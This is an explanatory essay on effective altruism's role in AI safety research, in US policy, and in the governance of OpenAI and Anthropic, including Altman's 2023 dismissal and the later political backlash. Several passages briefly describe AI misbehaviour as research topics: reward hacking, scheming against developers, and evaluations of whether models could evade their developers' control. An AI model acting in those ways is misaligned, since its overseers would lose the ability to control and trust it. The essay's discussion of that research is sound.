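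Ahmed isn't a neutral observer. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she called AI safety "a pretty niche set of ideas" and complained that the pursuit of AGI gets far more money than work on AI's everyday harms. She estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from the safety field, which could lead readers to mistake its views for a consensus. Her opinions don't invalidate the study, but a more sympathetic researcher might have emphasised different things.

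The community is also less uniform than the term suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer, a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected. The sample is too small to estimate how common each view is.

### How separate safety and ethics researchers are

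In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After a language model discarded irrelevant papers, 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors remained.

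Their main measure was co-authorship. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people on the same side of the divide. The two sides are similar in size, so random pairing would have produced about 50 percent. The figures for each side alone are lower, at 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers, because each collaboration across the divide counts toward both groups' totals.

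The separation also extends to indirect connections. Roytburg and Miller could link a safety author to an ethics author through a chain of no more than five co-authorships in 16.9 percent of pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a small elite. But the figure was still 52.9 percent with random labels, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific collaborators in the network. Also, 51 percent of authors with two or more papers had keywords from both lists across their work, so the 83.1 percent figure must depend heavily on how the study treated them.

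The study sorts papers by topic and doesn't record whether an author is an effective altruist or who paid for the work. A Google engineer who studies reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, counts as a safety researcher whether or not she is an effective altruist. The study also misses much AI safety research because it leaves out company reports, forum posts and papers that have appeared only as preprints.

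The divide may partly reflect training rather than ideology. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. The technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Someone who runs automated tests on models and someone who interviews people harmed by them might rarely write papers together even if they agreed about which dangers matter most. The study recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two groups together, so it probably underrepresents researchers who avoid the other group.

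### Where the main research directions came from

Several lines of research and policy that now matter to AI companies came largely from the network around effective altruism and the rationalist community, although worry about powerful machines is older than the movement.

Existential-risk forecasting tries to estimate when AGI will arrive and how likely disaster is. It suits both rationalists, who put probabilities on their beliefs, and effective altruists, who need such numbers to compare AI with other causes.

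Another is the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Testers try to find out whether a model could, for example, evade its developers' control or help a novice make a biological weapon. METR specialises in evaluating frontier models, as does Apollo Research, which MATS alumni helped to found.

Company scaling policies rely on these tests. In these policies, companies promise that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, they will put specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks.

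Robustness research has a different history. It studies whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when someone is trying to fool it. In the 2010s, machine learning researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice in a picture could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Their alarm didn't depend on a theory of superintelligence. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants had already spent decades learning to show that rare failures won't happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants alignment researchers to learn from those engineers' standards of evidence.

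"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano and four others, is harder to place. It set out five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot shouldn't knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Avoiding reward hacking: if its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it shouldn't simply close its eyes.
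- Scalable oversight: it should behave well even though people can check only some of its work.
- Safe exploration: it can experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

Roytburg and Miller present the paper as a technical version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns. That is partly right, but the problems the paper describes, such as a robot knocking over a vase, matter even to people who think superintelligence is a fantasy. The paper belongs to ordinary machine learning at least as much as to effective altruism, and it gave researchers a way to work on safety without taking a position on human extinction.

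Donors may have less influence on what researchers study than critics suppose. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributed that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, which receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Companies do a lot of this research themselves, so Hendrycks could still be right about Anthropic's influence.

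The network's publishing habits also affect how much scrutiny its research gets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Many researchers therefore post their results online, often on LessWrong, where they get quick, detailed comments from people who mostly share their assumptions. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

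Some critics think this insularity has already led to mistakes. One team compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with studies of ape language 50 years ago. They argued that researchers who already expect rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. With only ten papers, coded by one person, the study is a pilot. It also has no matching sample from the rest of machine learning, so it's unclear whether insularity is to blame.

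### Horizon fellows and Washington think tanks

Few congressional offices have staff who understand AI, and a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had used this arrangement. Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

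Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation for Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees important to AI rules.

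Politico also followed the money to the think tanks that advise Washington. The organisations denied that it affected their conclusions.

| Organisation | Open Philanthropy money that Politico found | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million for the first fellows | It doesn't screen for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices |
| RAND | $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for AI and biosecurity | Strict guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis |
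| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $97 million in 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding | It has complete discretion over its research and recommendations |
| Center for a New American Security | Several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre | It takes no institutional positions and has many funders |

Horizon's reply is incomplete. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but also that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Stating that interest could attract like-minded applicants even if the fellowship rejected no one for disagreeing.

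Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit its backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that money motivated its funders or grantees, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Their answers address financial motives but not Stretton's concern about policy interests, because a donor can want Congress to pass a particular law without profiting from it.

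Levine and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional fellows. Zwetsloot said that ideally government offices would have their own experts, who could help them resist corporate lobbying. Without a Horizon fellow in 2023, an office might have relied more on company lobbyists.

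### What the advisers changed

Politico gave much stronger evidence that Horizon fellows had access than that they affected policy. Two of them attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's office said his fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a semiconductor and science law, though that law does cover AI research.

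The clearest attempt to influence legislation came from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico described as a well-known effective altruist. In April 2023 he sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in another philanthropic network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet; RAND explained that the plan wasn't yet final. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley later included licensing in their legislative framework, but Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow had worked on it.

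Alstott's plan may have influenced the senators, but they could easily have got the idea elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to license companies that build advanced AI. People with ties to Open Philanthropy disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Congress has not passed a licensing law.

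Alstott also testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

The evidence is stronger for the executive branch. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. RAND promoted provisions that included a requirement for companies to report on their most powerful models. If the report is accurate, an organisation that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy helped write rules that took effect. However, RAND has advised the government since the 1940s, and the White House made the final decision.

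Effective altruism may also have gained influence through the government institutes that test AI models. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The British institute has since supplied mentors to MATS, and Christiano took his methods and contacts to its American counterpart. Many of the people who knew how to test for catastrophic risks had trained in one small field, so governments that wanted such tests had few other places to recruit. These appointments show that the network supplied expertise, but showing that it changed policy would require evidence from particular decisions, such as which dangers the institutes tested for and what ministers did with the results.

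## Founders and board members at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he returned to the job within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him held leading posts in organisations linked to effective altruism (EA), and many people in the AI industry blamed the movement for the crisis. Anthropic has closer ties to EA than OpenAI, through its founders' families and its first investors, though its leaders say they aren't part of the movement.

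### What OpenAI's board had the right to do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Building AI turned out to be very expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $13 billion without getting a seat on the board, and investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the mission came before their financial stake.

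OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power* explains that the majority could remove any director, including the chair, at any time and without cause. Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important."

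### The 2017 grant and Karnofsky's seat

OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal. It would give OpenAI $30 million in general support, or $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes these terms, and Good Ventures' notice of the grant gives the same figures.

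Open Philanthropy expected much more benefit from its partnership with OpenAI than from the money itself. It wanted to be close to an organisation trying to build transformative AI that did leading research and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

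Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI was one of the two best candidates. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant, but the conflict of interest remained.

One question Open Philanthropy set itself was whether the partnership would concretely change what OpenAI did. Outsiders still can't tell. Some supporters of the grant believe the board seat led to improvements but say confidentiality keeps anyone from describing them. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that much of the point had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents, though he accepted that faster AI progress leaves less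 time to prepare. Critics think the grant helped speed up the race to build powerful AI.

### Toner, McCauley and the other directors

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined OpenAI's board in November 2018. Karnofsky left in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner joined the board later that year. By November 2023 the board had six members.

| Director | Main job | Documented tie to EA | 17 November 2023 |
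|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Worked at Open Philanthropy, which later supplied almost all her centre's funding | Voted to remove Altman |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and RAND scientist | On the board of Effective Ventures; William MacAskill named her as a senior figure in the movement | Voted to remove Altman |
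| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his company Asana | Voted to remove Altman |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None beyond broadly sympathetic views about AI | Voted to remove Altman |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | None | Lost his seat |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None | Lost his job and his seat |

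Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counts Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as having deep ties to effective altruism. That seems right for Toner and McCauley, who also both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another EA-linked organisation. D'Angelo's ties are to Moskovitz's businesses, and a person can sit on a software company's board without sharing its founder's philosophy. OpenAI had told a journalist in September 2023 that "none of our board members are effective altruists". It probably meant that none of them accepted the label, since McCauley held one of the movement's most senior posts.

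These directors had enough votes only because Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had resigned from the board earlier in 2023. Their resignations reduced the board from nine members to six, and the votes needed for a removal from five to four.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that he would lose his job within minutes. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, without having told him about the meeting, but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

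By Saturday OpenAI's executives were trying to reassure the staff. In an internal memo, they blamed the dismissal on a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board" and ruled out malfeasance or safety practices as the cause, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital wanted Altman back. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but missed the deadline for a deal.

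Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was planning to rehire them. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of Twitch. They had also approached Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who refused to discuss a deal that could have merged the two companies. Dozens of employees announced they were quitting.

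On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. Then 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors stepped down. Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was back in charge by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo kept his and joined a temporary board with the economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former head of Salesforce, who became chair. Altman and Brockman didn't get their seats back immediately, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft, which had had no place on the board, gained a non-voting observer. Nadella played a key role in bringing Altman back and choosing the new directors, according to ABC7 News'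 *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### Why the directors did it

People who followed the crisis suspected that the directors thought Altman was building AI too recklessly, that they no longer trusted him, or that they objected to his commercial plans. Evidence has since come from an investigation and a trial. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents before reporting in March 2024. In spring 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the charity's mission came to trial, and jurors heard sworn testimony from most of the people involved.

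WilmerHale rejected the safety explanation, which critics of effective altruism usually prefer. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons. Shear also denied that a disagreement over safety caused the dismissal. The review isn't conclusive, because OpenAI has published only a summary and its new board had an interest in playing down safety problems. But Toner's and McCauley's own accounts are mostly about honesty and oversight, and they don't describe the vote as an attempt to slow OpenAI down.

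Those accounts do include allegations that Altman misled the board about safety. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. At the trial Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Schizer was assuming that the allegation was true and had no role in proving it.

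The evidence that the directors had lost trust in Altman is much stronger. Toner testified that no single event had caused the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, and said the process started when Sutskever confided his worries to her. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Khaleej Times (2026) reports in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* that Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

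Toner and McCauley have an obvious reason to justify their votes, but Sutskever and Murati are harder to dismiss as witnesses because both later supported Altman's return. Sutskever also wrote his memo before the vote, so he can't have invented its complaints afterwards to defend himself. But he had a grievance, because Altman had reduced his role in October 2023.

WilmerHale found that OpenAI's board had acted within its powers when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Both findings can be true, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that another board would tolerate. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman told the jury that he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but the case was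 about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

OpenAI also had a commercial conflict. In the months before his dismissal, Altman was seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip business, which Sutskever and his allies opposed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company's focus shifted from research toward products during her years there. But OpenAI's lawyers played recordings of McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders thought huge outside investment was necessary, according to The American Bazaar (2026). If McCauley believed that, she probably didn't vote to remove Altman merely because he was raising money.

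The board's loss of trust in Altman is therefore the best explanation of the vote, though it can't be fully separated from concerns about safety. The directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the company, including how it tested its models. A director who thinks AI could kill everyone will probably tolerate less deception from the person building it, so effective altruism may have made Toner and McCauley more willing to act. But they needed two more votes, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of Quora.

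### Why the board lost

The commercial explanation is more useful for understanding what happened after the vote. Investors were about to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Many employees were surely loyal to Altman or angry at the lack of an explanation, but they also stood to lose a lot of money.

OpenAI's bylaws let the directors fire Altman but gave them no way to keep his staff. Fortune noted at the time that the company was "entirely dependent on Microsoft's cloud computing data centers" to train and run its models. Once Microsoft had hired Altman and his staff were ready to follow, the directors risked being left with a charity that had almost no one to carry out its mission, while the same people went on building AI at Microsoft, which had no such mission. Even a director who cared only about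 safety might have preferred to take Altman back. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

Altman had said that the board could fire him. Toby Ord brought up this remark in an interview for *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023), saying, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Jaan Tallinn, who had put millions into EA-linked nonprofits and AI companies, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world shouldn't rely on them.

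One reply to Tallinn is that a single badly prepared dismissal proves little. WilmerHale found that the directors had rushed and hadn't warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry, or let Altman answer their concerns. An early report suggested that they hadn't consulted lawyers or communications professionals. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out that some directors had very little experience on other boards, and that companies of OpenAI's size usually have 8 to 15 directors. If the board had shown employees Sutskever's memo on the first day, far fewer might have signed the letter.

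The reply rebuts the claims that effective altruists can't govern a company and that a nonprofit board can never dismiss a popular chief executive. It is weaker against Tallinn, who argued only that people shouldn't rely on such arrangements, because this safeguard failed the first time anyone used it. Better preparation also wouldn't have changed Microsoft's control of the computers or the value of the employees' shares. Any board would face this problem if its staff could leave together for a rich competitor, so it has little to do with effective altruism.

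The failure also ended most of the influence that Open Philanthropy had sought in 2017. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, who had led the Gates Foundation, Sony's legal department and the delivery company Instacart. Campbell worried that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience". By the end of that year OpenAI had told her that it was dissolving her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

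### How Anthropic started and who paid for it

Seven former senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, almost three years before the board tried to remove Altman. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. Dario told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he hadn't left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling AI. He said he had his own view of how to build AI safely and thought it was more productive to try it at a new company than to keep arguing with someone else about theirs.

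Anthropic's early investors included three of the most important donors to AI safety. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In April 2022 the company raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses, or around 70 percent of the two rounds combined. After FTX collapsed that November, its administrators took over the shares and sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

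These investors bought shares that could make them richer, so their money differed from a charitable grant. Still, Anthropic's funding counted as EA-linked in 2022 because most of it came from the movement's donors. That changed once Google and Amazon had invested billions of dollars. Tallinn's scepticism in 2023 about governance that depends on good intentions is notable because he had been the lead investor in a company trying another version of it.

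### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has had ordinary shareholders from the start, although it is legally a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to the personal site jeanne-s, such a company doesn't have to put its mission above profits but can't ignore the mission entirely.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in September 2023, is meant to give the company's mission more protection. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one director at first and, in stages, a majority of the board.

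Several differences make a sudden dismissal less likely than it was at OpenAI. The trustees don't run Anthropic or sit on its board, so if they lost confidence in Amodei they would have to act through the directors. Shareholders elect the rest of the board, so they are less likely to be taken by surprise. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That might protect the company from foolish trustees, but investors could also use it to weaken the trust if it seriously threatened their interests. The founders have separate power through their special share, which carries a narrow majority of ordinary shareholder votes. None of these arrangements would stop Anthropic's researchers from leaving with a chief executive the board had dismissed.

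The first five trustees had many connections to effective altruism. Zachary Robinson was then running the American arm of Effective Ventures and later took over the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell had supported. Jason Matheny headed RAND, which had just received large grants from Open Philanthropy. He left within a few months to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano, the fifth trustee, left in 2024 when he joined the American government's AI Safety Institute.

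### Anthropic's distance from effective altruism

The Trump adviser whose memo circulated in the White House called these relationships "The Anthropic knot". The Amodeis deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Curi and Caputo report that Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles that guide Anthropic's model Claude, has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

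The ties described in the memo are real, and they go beyond early investors and trustees. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy while he was at OpenAI, and Karnofsky, his brother-in-law, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. But Amodei's advice was technical and didn't commit him to the movement's ethics, nor did his sister's marriage to Karnofsky commit her to them. These ties don't show that either sibling founded or led the movement.

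Askell's remark may well describe Anthropic fairly now that it has thousands of employees, but it fits the early years less well. Although Anthropic's leaders can truthfully say that they aren't effective altruists, the company depended on three of the movement's donors, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, for most of its money when it was small.

### Christiano's return to OpenAI in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He still advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will stay out of its model evaluations and any of its work that concerns OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting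 observer on the company's board.

The nonprofit still has considerable formal power. After a restructuring in October 2025, it owned 26 percent of the company to Microsoft's 27 percent, but it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The campaign group Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring a loss for the public. In its view, the nonprofit now controls the company's safety and security decisions but no longer manages the rest of the business.

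Christiano also sits on the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to fix a model or delay its release, according to Inside Philanthropy. D'Angelo is also a member, and he is the only one of the four directors who removed Altman who is still on the board. In lectures in late 2026, Christiano argued that AI companies should probably slow down now, though he and Wiblin make clear that he was speaking only for himself. He has one of the 11 seats on the Foundation's board and no vote on the company's, so he would have to persuade other directors to hold back a model.

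## The political backlash from November 2023 to the end of 2026

Effective altruism (EA) lost standing in the AI industry after Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, and by September 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking it by name. Damage to the movement's reputation, defeats for the policies its members backed, and setbacks to AI safety itself often came at different times and for different reasons. Legislators can pass a law while disliking some of the people who promoted it, and AI safety suffers a setback when, for example, a government testing centre stops publishing its results. Officials attacked the movement most fiercely in the same weeks that the heads of leading AI companies began asking for a slower pace.

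### The rise of accelerationism

Accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible. The best-known version of this view, effective accelerationism or e/acc, started on Twitter in 2022, and its name parodies effective altruism. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed existential risk among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. He argued that AI could prevent many deaths and that slowing it would let those deaths happen, which he called a form of murder.

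Accelerationism was already growing before the crisis at OpenAI, but the crisis let its supporters portray effective altruists as a danger to successful companies. Semafor reported within days that the industry was turning against effective altruism. The collapse of FTX a year earlier had made effective altruists look unreliable with money, but founders and investors cared more that the OpenAI crisis made them look like bad business partners.

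The damage in 2023 was mostly to the movement's reputation. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI less than three weeks before Altman's dismissal, and the American and British governments were setting up institutes to test frontier models.

### SB 1047 and Biden's executive order

The first big policy defeat was over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy.

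OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

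Newsom may have had political reasons he didn't give, since some of the state's most powerful companies wanted a veto. But his stated objections were to the bill's design and would apply equally to a bill that no effective altruist had supported. It's hard to say how much, if at all, the movement's bad reputation contributed to the veto.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the requirement that companies report to the government on their most powerful models, which RAND had promoted with funding from Open Philanthropy. Again, effective altruism was not the stated reason. The Republican platform had promised the repeal months earlier on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

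The revocation also signalled less official interest in AI safety itself. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris the next month that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The administration kept the government's AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

### David Sacks and the fight over state laws

Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his first "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would hurt smaller competitors. Scribner reports that he later made a similar accusation against a network of EA-linked organisations, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

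While Sacks attacked the movement's reputation, the administration and its allies in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republican and Democratic states had passed AI laws that their senators wanted to keep, so probably few of the 99 voted to remove the moratorium in order to help effective altruists.

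Trump then tried to achieve much the same result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law.

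Colorado rewrote its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. But the original law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, which had worried AI ethics researchers far more than effective altruists. Weakening it set back AI regulation, but it is a poor example of a defeat for effective altruism.

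### The two political committees

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC, Leading the Future. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither Anthropic nor Amodei identifies with effective altruism, so their money alone doesn't make Public First EA-linked.

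The committees fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future contributed $8 million toward defeating him and that Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

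Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the two networks' spending through campaign finance records. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on the Bores race, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). NDTV Profit's figures for that race add up to slightly more, $23 million, but either total is huge for one primary.

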